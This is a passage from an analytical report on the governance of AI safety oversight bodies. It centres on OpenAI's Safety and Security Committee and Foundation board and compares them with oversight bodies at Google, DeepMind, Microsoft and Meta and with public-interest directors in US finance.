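1. OpenAI's staff test whether it has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in any of the three areas. (In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed such risks, which OpenAI disputes, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

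2. The Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and recommends safeguards.

3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendations and decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

4. The SSC oversees that decision and can require more safeguards or halt the release.

The framework and the memorandum describe the fourth step differently. The memorandum's "approval right" suggests that nothing can launch until the committee agrees. Under the framework, management decides and the committee provides oversight. Suppose the committee receives a long safety report on Thursday for a Monday launch and can't finish reading it in time. If the launch needs the committee's approval, it has to wait, but if the committee can only intervene, the launch goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

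In practice, the committee may review every major model before launch. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data before a "final review" had caused other delays. The contract between the Foundation and the company would settle this, but it isn't public. The memorandum adds only that the approval right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and outsiders know little about that practice.

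In 2024 OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would approve the framework for model launches, which gives it some influence over the thresholds. The committee also receives reports on models after their release and could require new safeguards then.

The committee's powers during development are less clear. It oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, but the strongest measure in either state's conditions is halting a release. Stopping a large training run could cost more than delaying a product, and OpenAI might argue that the attorneys general did not intend the committee's powers to extend that far. The July incident took place during internal testing, when there was no release to halt.

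Under the framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In a review of the company's first months under the conditions, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had rated its forthcoming model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and planned to release it soon, without having updated the framework. OpenAI had slowed some training, introduced measures such as isolated test environments, and promised an update. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC approved proceeding before the framework was updated.

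Some risks may never pass through the four steps. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said his committee's work covers all of safety and security, including chatbots' effects on mental health. The Preparedness Framework's three categories don't include mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and applies to incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An unhealthy attachment to a chatbot would fit poorly there too, so the committee would have to ask about such a chatbot on its own initiative.

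### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's board chooses the SSC's members, as boards normally do. The memorandum named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but did not give him a fixed term or protect him from removal. The chair cannot also sit on the company's board, and for most of the following year Kolter was the only Foundation director who met that condition. Two directors now meet it, so the board could replace him with the other.

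By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is therefore held mostly by people who are company directors themselves. If the SSC halted a model and the company released it anyway, those nine people would be a majority of the board that had to respond.

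This worried some observers from the start. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delays is now at least some evidence that it has. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but that, for people on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

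A reasonable legal defense of having directors sit on both boards is that they must put the mission first on safety and security whichever board they are acting for, so their two sets of duties no longer conflict. Directors who attend both boards also know more about the business than outsiders would, and can explain the committee's concerns to the people who have to act on them. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on their duties to each board, although the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

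The rule governs what directors consider, but they still have other interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers to be profiled on OpenAI's website. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists other ties. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs the software company Sierra, an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

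None of this necessarily breaks the conditions. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who meets that test. Altman was the only director on the company's staff, so the board can easily satisfy a narrow reading of the rule. Still, a customer may not want to delay a product its own business is waiting for, and a shareholder in a supplier may not want OpenAI to slow down.

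The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, or 26% of the total. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the company's October 2025 value of about $500 billion would bring it to around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warned that this financial interest could bias the SSC towards speed. The money would go to charity and not to the directors, which makes the temptation weaker but also easier to justify, because a director could think of the hospitals that a successful launch would pay for. Anthropic's Trust does not face this problem because it has no financial stake.

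### What counts as safety and security

The scope of both the mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right depends on the meaning of "safety and security", which neither state's conditions define. The mission-only rule does extend to all the actions and decisions that SSC members take in that role. On one reading, the committee can therefore bring a subject within the rule by taking it up, which would let it set some of its own boundaries.

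A model that helps people make pathogens is clearly a safety matter. It is harder to classify a contract with the Pentagon, a plan to show advertisements to lonely users, or a decision to train models in a way that makes their reasoning harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed its Pentagon contract. It also regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because of its cost.

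If the company's lawyers and the committee disagreed about a borderline case, they would first consult the 2024 resolution and the contract. OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing both documents. Until it does, the public can't tell how much authority the committee has, even with an attorney general's promise to protect it.

### What a stock listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). A month earlier, a coalition of critics had asked California's attorney general to examine whether the Foundation's governance protected it well enough from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project.

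All of the memorandum's terms remain in force when the company goes public. New shareholders would have no vote on the SSC's members, since the committee belongs to a charity that has no shareholders. They could still put pressure on the company's board, because the company's charter lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but the removals could make the remaining directors more wary of opposing shareholders.

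The Foundation's own shares make such a vote difficult to win. If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, about nine in ten of the other shareholders' votes would have to go against a director. A listing normally involves selling new shares, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage. At 20%, its opponents would need about 83% of the other votes, and at 10%, about 74%. Large investors who agreed with each other might manage that after an expensive delay.

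A listing would also let shareholders sue with a much smaller holding. The mission-only rule would give directors a good defence if they had delayed a model for safety reasons. It would help them less if the dispute was about whether the delay concerned safety, so the missing definition could matter more after a listing.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a share sale. Most new classes of stock that vote on directors need the Foundation's approval, so it can protect its position. But to do so, the Foundation's board would have to oppose a plan that most of its members had probably already approved as directors of the company.

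### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation filled the second non-profit-only seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. It appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

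Christiano is a more convincing choice than the conditions required. They called for a director who did not sit on the company's board, but that person did not have to know about AI safety or join the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

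He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations while he holds both posts.

The *OpenAI Report Card* treated Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and suggested that it was a public relations move, since it came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. The timing makes that plausible. But a director appointed for publicity can still vote, and one with Christiano's reputation could cause OpenAI a lot of trouble by resigning.

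If the four earlier members all stayed, the SSC now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need at least one of those three to vote with them to halt a model.

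## What other AI developers have set up or abandoned

OpenAI would have to notify California before it weakened its Safety and Security Committee. Google, Microsoft and Meta have created oversight bodies too, but only Meta gave one a comparable legal footing.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. The council had no power to make decisions. TIME reported that Google had asked eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that they were to meet four times that year and would also have discussed military work and AI's usefulness to authoritarian states.

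Google cancelled the council because of a dispute over its membership. Thousands of employees signed an open letter asking Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on LGBTQ people and immigrants. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google then added a note to the top of its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

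Google could dissolve the council without anyone's consent. It also seems to have had no procedure for settling a challenge to one member, so it ended the whole council over a dispute about a single appointment.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders had sought a much stronger arrangement when they sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine 1843, reported that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. It gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might create. The board's members were never made public, but they were rumoured to include all three founders.

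Formally, this was a greater power than Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee has. But it took effect only once AGI existed, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Until then, the ethics board may have had nothing to decide. The contract would also have been hard to enforce, because Google owned DeepMind, the other party, after the sale. Unless the founders had kept a right to sue in their own names, DeepMind would have had to sue its parent company.

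DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. The Verge reported that DeepMind's work would now go before Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

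DeepMind's founders could have refused to sell to Google in 2014, but by 2021 they had little bargaining power. Anthropic, by contrast, planned for its Trust from its first large funding round.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary on LessWrong, describes how Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, and how Alex Turner resigned after trying to prevent the deal. According to the commentary, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, DeepMind had lost that protection within twelve years.

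### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind, as the laboratory is now called, relies on groups of its own managers and staff. In April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) described two of them: a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews its work, and an AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) also describes a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, whose members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors.

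The Launch Review forum has the most concrete job of the four. Its approval power resembles that of OpenAI's committee, but its members presumably answer to executives who want the launch to go ahead. Alphabet's directors could make the Futures Council somewhat more independent of management, but Google describes the council as a complement to the launch reviews, not as a body that can overrule them.

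In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An analysis of the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and found that the framework still depended on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Google rearranged much of this structure within a month. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, as TIME's *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside* (2026) reported, and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the Gemini models, Google co-founder Sergey Brin became more directly involved, and Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai pressed the teams to move faster.

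Later that month Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). They may be wrong, but no trustee or outside official appears to have had a right to object. DeepMind had no independent structure, so its caution had depended a good deal on who ran it.

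### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. In a 2023 statement to the British government, Microsoft said the two companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

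Microsoft had reportedly already bypassed the joint board. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, which found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and the board had not cleared it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which covers an earlier report of the same test, says OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

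Microsoft's statement and the New Yorker's account can both be true. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 properly before its general release in March 2023, months after some people in India had started using it.

If the account is right, the board failed even though it had a well-defined decision to make. Microsoft had both the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could launch first and deal with the complaints later. A designer could make this harder by giving the overseers control of something the launch needs, such as a signature that the engineers' release system requires before it will run. A contract could also set a penalty for launching without approval.

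### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether individual posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is legally separate from Meta, so it is not strictly an internal body, but Meta created it, funds it and appoints its trustees. It is the closest parallel to Anthropic's Trust because both rely on a purpose trust under Delaware law. Lawfare reports that Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into the trust to pay for the board's first six years.

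Anthropic's trustees hold a share that lets them elect directors. Meta's trustees hold money, which they can use to pay people to criticise Meta, but they can't replace anyone who runs the company.

**Members.** The Oversight Board's charter (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who serve up to three terms of three years. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members jointly with them. A committee of the board now proposes new members and the trustees appoint them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, and a member's pay cannot depend on how the board rules, so members are well protected if a decision displeases Meta.

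**Rulings.** Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear. Its rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, and its bylaws give Meta seven days to comply (Oversight Board, 2025). In September 2026, for example, the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video of a British local politician that Meta had decided to leave up. The video contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*.

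Meta's Oversight Board can make binding rulings, but its power is narrow. Meta applies a ruling to identical posts only if it considers this technically and operationally feasible. The board can't review content on WhatsApp, Messenger or Facebook's marketplace. An ordinary case can take 90 days to select and about 90 more to decide, by which time most people who were going to see the post have seen it. Meta must supply the basic facts of each case, but it can refuse requests for more information if it considers the information unnecessary for the decision or sees a legal, privacy or safety problem.

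Meta's Oversight Board can recommend policy changes but not require them, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days. The board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the board may have persuaded Meta to make changes it would otherwise have refused, or it may have learned to ask for things Meta would accept. The figure also gives equal weight to a clearer notice to users and a major change of policy.

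The board seems to have had less influence on the largest decision of the period. In January 2025 Meta cut back fact-checking and relaxed its limits on what people could say about immigration and gender identity, which it could do without the board's approval. The board sharply criticised the changes that April and urged Meta to assess the harm they might do, as GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* reports, but by then they had been in force for months.

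Meta cannot abolish its Oversight Board's powers alone, whereas the fictional Harrow AI abolished its Release Council's powers in a Friday vote. To change the charter, Meta needs the agreement of a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees. To amend the bylaws on its own duties, Meta needs the trustees' consent, and to remove one of the board's powers it also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the board. The bylaws on which cases users may bring are easier to change. Meta must consult the board about them, but only the trustees can block a change.

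The weak point of Meta's Oversight Board is its budget. Meta can't take back what it has paid into the board's trust, but it can decline to pay more. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year. In May 2026 the board announced additional funding to keep it running through 2028. MediaPost put the amount at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year. Carozza, the board's co-chair, presented the funding as a renewed commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

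Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that Meta had reduced the board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might end it after that. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the board. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body that would do similar work for other technology companies.

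The board would have needed an endowment to be safe from this kind of pressure. A trust that spends 4% of its assets a year needs $750 million, nearly six times what Facebook first put in, to spend $30 million a year without asking for more. Few companies would give that much to an untested institution. A cheaper compromise would be to pay several years ahead and top up the fund every year, so that the oversight body would still have money for years after the company lost patience with it.

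### AI models at Meta and xAI

The Oversight Board has no authority over Meta's AI models. It can rule on a deepfake that someone posts on Facebook, but it can't delay the release of the model that made it. The board has only the powers its charter expressly grants, and those don't include decisions about releasing models.

The Oversight Board has started to study AI models. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that some of the most widely used were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the board tested ten models, including one from xAI. The board did this as research, and none of the companies, including Meta, had to act on the results.

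Meta's board has a privacy committee because of a US government order, but the company hasn't announced a trust or committee with power over its frontier models. Neither has xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Either company may have internal reviewers it hasn't described publicly. Like Google's, these reviewers would have only the powers that management chose to give them.

### What helped a body to last

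| Body | Legal basis | Money of its own | What it decides | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | None | None known | Nothing, advice only | Ended after nine days in 2019 |
| DeepMind's ethics board | A contract with Google | None known | Who controls a future AGI | Unclear since 2021 |
| Deployment Safety Board | An agreement between two companies | None known | Whether a model is ready for release | Reportedly bypassed in 2022, present status unclear |
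| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Company procedure | None known | Whether to release a model | Operating in 2026 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust and a charter | Irrevocable payments from Meta | Whether a post stays up | Operating, with less money |

Only the Oversight Board had a legal instrument that its sponsor, Meta, couldn't cancel alone, money that Meta no longer controlled, and a regular supply of cases to decide. Each seems to have helped. The trust and charter made abolition slow and public, the money kept the board running when attitudes at Meta changed, and the cases gave it an ongoing reason to exist. Because DeepMind's ethics board was waiting for an event that might be decades away, it could fade without anyone noticing.

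One success is weak evidence, though. Meta also had little reason to attack the Oversight Board, because restoring or removing a single post costs the company almost nothing, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars. The Launch Review forum has lasted without a trust or protected funds, perhaps because Google's managers can change it whenever they like.

A body's age is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Better evidence is that the company changed a costly decision because of the body and left the body's powers and budget alone afterwards.

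## Choosing who appoints the overseers, with lessons from exchanges and Federal Home Loan Banks

A company that sets up an oversight body usually picks its first members, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did. Who picks their successors matters more in the long run. That could be the company's managers, its shareholders, the overseers themselves, the industry they supervise, or the government. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, and the OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the members of the Safety and Security Committee.

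Both arrangements are too new to have much of a record. American finance has a longer one, because for decades the law has required or encouraged some exchanges and lenders to have public-interest directors, who represent the public or a group such as investors or borrowers.

### Managers: the New York Stock Exchange

American stock exchanges largely regulate themselves. They write rules for the brokers who trade on them and punish those who break the rules. In 2003 the members of the New York Stock Exchange also owned it, so they had a reason to be lenient with one another.

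Section 6(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an exchange's rules to give its members fair representation in selecting directors and running the exchange. At least one director must represent investors and the companies whose shares trade there, and must have no association with a broker, a dealer or a member of the exchange. The section does not give investors a say in choosing that director.

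At the New York Stock Exchange, Richard Grasso, the chairman and chief executive, seems to have largely chosen the directors who oversaw him. In IR Impact's *Reigniting reform* (2003), the governance researcher Nell Minow called the board a "self-perpetuating loop that had Grasso picking his own directors". The directors included the heads of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. According to a Washington Post report cited in ICMR's *Governance Issues at the New York Stock Exchange*, Grasso also appointed the members of the committee that set his pay, some of whom worked for firms the exchange regulated.

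It can make sense to let managers choose the overseers, because managers know what the work involves and are more likely to be frank with people they trust. But an overseer who was appointed by a manager may find it awkward to question that manager's conduct, especially about pay.

In August 2003 the exchange announced that it had paid Grasso $139.5 million in savings and retirement benefits. William Donaldson, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had been pressing the exchange since March to review its governance. He then demanded a full account of the pay and how the exchange had set it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Rips Huge Grasso Pay Package*.

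H. Carl McCall, a former comptroller of New York State, replied. He was one of the exchange's public directors and by then chaired the pay committee. McCall (2003) enclosed the committee's minutes, but explained that the exchange took none when directors met without management. Outside directors can speak most freely in those meetings, so there are no minutes to show how hard they questioned the package there. McCall added that Grasso would give up a further $48 million.

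On 17 September the board voted 13 to 7 for Grasso to go (Chapman, 2003, *NYSE’s $188 million man forced out*). The directors acted only after three weeks of public anger. One of them had told the New York Times that Grasso's future depended on the floor traders' support and the SEC's reaction, according to Investment Executive's *Fate of NYSE CEO in hands of undecided*.

A public director chaired the pay committee when the payout took place, and the board reversed its opinion of Grasso only under pressure from outside the boardroom. One case about pay is weak evidence of whether public directors made the exchange any stricter with brokers.

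### Any method, with rules on who qualifies: futures exchanges

Futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, also police their own members. By the 2000s, many were changing from members' clubs into for-profit companies. Their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), worried that they might neglect their regulatory duties when enforcement was bad for business, or use their powers to hurt competitors.

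Guidance from the CFTC (2007) called for public directors to hold at least 35% of the seats on an exchange's board and on its executive committee. The CFTC had originally proposed 50%. The guidance is a safe harbour, so an exchange that follows all of it satisfies the rule on conflicts of interest. An exchange that prefers another arrangement must convince the CFTC that it works.

In the 2007 version, the exchange's board had to find, on the record, that a public director had no relationship with the exchange that could reasonably affect their judgment. Several ties ruled a candidate out automatically, including working for the exchange or one of its members, or receiving more than $100,000 a year from them apart from director's fees. The limit also covered payments to the director's firm and close family, and ties from the previous year counted. The exchange had to tell the CFTC which directors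 it considered public and why.

The CFTC let exchanges choose their public directors however they liked. One exchange, whose board appointed its public directors, had warned that elected ones could become beholden to the people who elected them, especially if the job was paid. The trade association FIA had suggested that existing public directors nominate their successors. The CFTC did expect public directors to have terms and protection from removal at least as good as those of other directors.

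This approach keeps out candidates with obvious conflicts, but not those who are merely agreeable. On a board of 20, seven public directors would meet the 35% standard. The other 13 could outvote them and, if the board made the appointments, choose their replacements.

The guidance partly makes up for this by giving public directors a committee of their own, the regulatory oversight committee. It works as follows:

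1. The board sets up a permanent committee made up only of public directors, and gives it enough authority, resources and time to do its job.

2. The committee monitors whether the exchange's regulatory programme is adequate, effective and independent.

3. It oversees every part of the programme, including surveillance of trading, audits of member firms and investigations.

4. It reviews the regulatory budget and the number, hiring, dismissal and pay of regulatory staff.

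5. It supervises the chief regulatory officer, who reports to it directly.

6. It recommends improvements and advises the board on how proposed rule changes would affect regulation.

7. Every year it reports to both the board and the CFTC on the programme's costs, staffing and disciplinary cases, and on how well the disciplinary panels have performed.

Suppose the surveillance staff suspect a trading firm that pays a tenth of the exchange's fees. The head of sales would like the case dropped and might ask the chief executive to move two investigators to other work. The chief regulatory officer can take this to the committee, which reviews staffing and would have to account for it in a report to the CFTC. The committee doesn't run the investigation, and the full board could still overrule it, but the board would be overruling directors who report to the CFTC every year.

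There is little evidence that any of this improves regulation. Exchanges complained that the CFTC had not shown that futures markets had a problem. The CFTC replied that it was acting to prevent one, and pointed to growing competition and changes in ownership. Supporters of two smaller exchanges predicted that public directors would lack interest and experience, and the CFTC answered that these supporters had no empirical evidence. But the CFTC's own cost-benefit analysis did not measure what public directors had achieved, even though nonmembers already made up at least 20% of the board at several exchanges.

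The CFTC suspended the guidance while it reworked the definition of a public director, and lifted the suspension in *Conflicts of Interest in Self-Regulation and Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2009). In 2024 it proposed binding governance rules, including sections on board composition and nominating committees. It withdrew the proposal in September 2025. One reason it gave in *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities Regarding Governance* (2025) was that many exchanges belonged to larger groups that already had their own standards.

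### The industry's members: Federal Home Loan Banks

The 11 Federal Home Loan Banks lend cheaply to their members, the roughly 6,500 banks, credit unions, insurers and other lenders that own them. Congress created the system in 1932 to support home lending. The Home Loan Banks are exempt from most taxes and can borrow at rates only slightly above the government's. In return, they have public duties, such as spending at least 10% of their earnings on affordable housing. The members are shareholders, customers and voters, and each role gives them a reason to prefer cheap loans and good dividends to more housing grants.

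Directors from member institutions must hold a majority of the seats on each Federal Home Loan Bank's board, and independent directors must hold at least 40%. The U.S. Code requires at least two of the independent directors to have more than four years' experience representing consumer or community interests in banking services, credit needs, housing or financial consumer protection. No independent director may work for a member or sit on a member's board.

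The government used to appoint some of the Federal Home Loan Banks' directors, including two of the 11 on each original board. Until 2008 the system's regulator appointed the independent directors, and at least two at each bank had to come from organisations that had represented consumers or communities for more than two years. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 gave the choice to the banks and their members. It also changed the qualification for the two public-interest seats from the record of the candidate's employer to the candidate's own experience.

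*Federal Home Loan Bank System Boards of Directors and Executive Management* (2024), a proposal by the present regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), describes how the choice now works. The bank's board consults a council that advises it on affordable housing, then nominates candidates. It sends their applications to the FHFA, which has two weeks to comment. The board must consider the comments but generally does not need the agency's approval. Members throughout the district then vote.

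If a board of 15 has nine directors from member institutions and six independent directors, and it nominates by simple majority, the nine can pick every candidate. An applicant for a public-interest seat might have campaigned for the bank to spend 20% of its earnings on affordable housing, up from 10%. If the bank earns $500 million a year, that would cost another $50 million, some of which the members might have received as dividends. They may admire her and elect her anyway, but they would be voting for someone whose proposal would make their own investment less profitable.

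Election by members has advantages. Members understand the business and stand to lose money if a weak board lets a bank make bad loans. Election also stops politicians from using the seats to reward their friends. But it protects the bank's financial safety, which members care about too, much better than it ensures that the bank carries out public duties that cost them money.

### What the housing regulator's review found

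When the FHFA reviewed the Federal Home Loan Bank system, it asked in its *FHLBank 3.13.23 Roundtable Discussion Questions* (2023) whether members had too much control over the selection of independent directors, and whether the qualifications for public-interest seats ensured that consumers and communities had a voice.

The review, *FHLBank System at 100*, appeared that November. In it, the FHFA planned four changes to the make-up of the boards, and members would keep their vote under all of them. The agency would recognise more kinds of expertise in ordinary independent directors, encourage banks to look for gaps in their boards' knowledge, and make it easier to nominate technical specialists. It would also clarify that a candidate for a public-interest seat must have advocated for consumers or communities, or acted mainly for their direct benefit.

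It is a little surprising that this still needed clarifying 15 years after the law changed. In its 2024 proposal, the FHFA explained that banks, potential directors and trade groups had often asked who qualified, and added that the industry already had more than adequate representation among the other directors. This suggests that some candidates for the public's seats had only a loose connection with the public, though the agency did not say how many.

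The review also criticised the boards' decisions on pay. The boards normally compared their executives' salaries with those at commercial banks of a similar size, even though the Home Loan Banks take less risk and have a public purpose. The FHFA called this a key driver of high pay. It also planned to amend its rules to make each bank's public mission a core responsibility of its board. Neither criticism singled out the public-interest directors, but they had evidently not prevented the problem.

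One part of the 2024 proposal might have made these directors less independent. It would have let banks adopt bylaws allowing two-thirds of the board to remove a director for cause, including poor performance. Removal would take ten votes on the board of 15, so the nine directors from member institutions would need only one of the other six. A housing advocate who annoyed the other directors could be removed on a claim of poor performance.

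The FHFA withdrew the proposal in October 2025 and no longer intended to issue a final version, according to its *Withdrawal of Published Proposed Rules*. Other reforms from the review also looked unlikely to go ahead under the agency's new director, Bill Pulte, according to National Mortgage News' *Pulte responds to Democrats on FHLBs, meeting transparency*.

There is some evidence that the independent seats bring in people with different experience. In a survey of directors by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, those from member institutions more often reported experience in accounting and banking, while independent directors more often reported experience in affordable housing and community development. But neither GAO's comparison nor the FHFA's discussion of boards measured whether public-interest directors led a bank to lend differently, spend more on housing or pay its executives less.

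The 2008 change soon replaced the banks' government-appointed directors with elected ones, but it coincided with the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, so it would be very hard to tell which changes in the banks' behaviour came from the new directors. Without the crisis, comparing the same banks before and after the change could have been a useful test.

### The government: Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

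The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company charged with building a satellite network that would serve national needs and, as *Domestic Satellite, 1970* (1970) recorded, contribute to world peace. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent, and shareholders elected the others.

Herman Schwartz, a law professor, examined the presidentially appointed seats on Comsat's board in the Harvard Law Review in 1965. A long-standing finding is that such directors were unsure whom they served. The president appointed them, presumably for the public's sake, but they had no legal duties beyond those of the other directors. If a cheaper satellite service would have helped the public and hurt the shareholders, an appointed director had no clear instruction about which to put first. The legal status of a seat could also be uncertain. A governor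 who held one asked his state's judges whether it counted as an office under the federal government, in a case published by Leagle.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange later raised a similar objection with the CFTC, arguing that public directors' duty to the public would conflict with their duty to shareholders. The CFTC answered that the law gives the exchange itself a public duty, so every director shares it, including those the industry chooses. This arrangement is better than Comsat's because public directors don't have to invent a role or defend it against colleagues who believe they have a different job.

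The president could also appoint five directors each to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were shareholder-owned companies with a public mission to support the mortgage market. These directors were often close to the industry. The five whom Jimmy Carter reappointed to Fannie Mae's board included a past president of the National Association of Realtors and an executive active in the National Association of Home Builders, according to the White House's *Federal National Mortgage Association Reappointment of Five Members of the Board* (1978). People who sold and built houses had good reason to want Fannie Mae to support as many mortgages as possible.

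Their terms were also short. Carter had first appointed the five only a year earlier, and the directors Ronald Reagan chose in May 1987 were to serve until the 1988 annual meeting (White House, 1987). A director who wanted to stay had to keep the president's favour. NPR's *Political Networks of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008) described both companies as having government power brokers among their directors and staff, which suggests that a seat could serve as a political reward or help the company gain influence in Washington.

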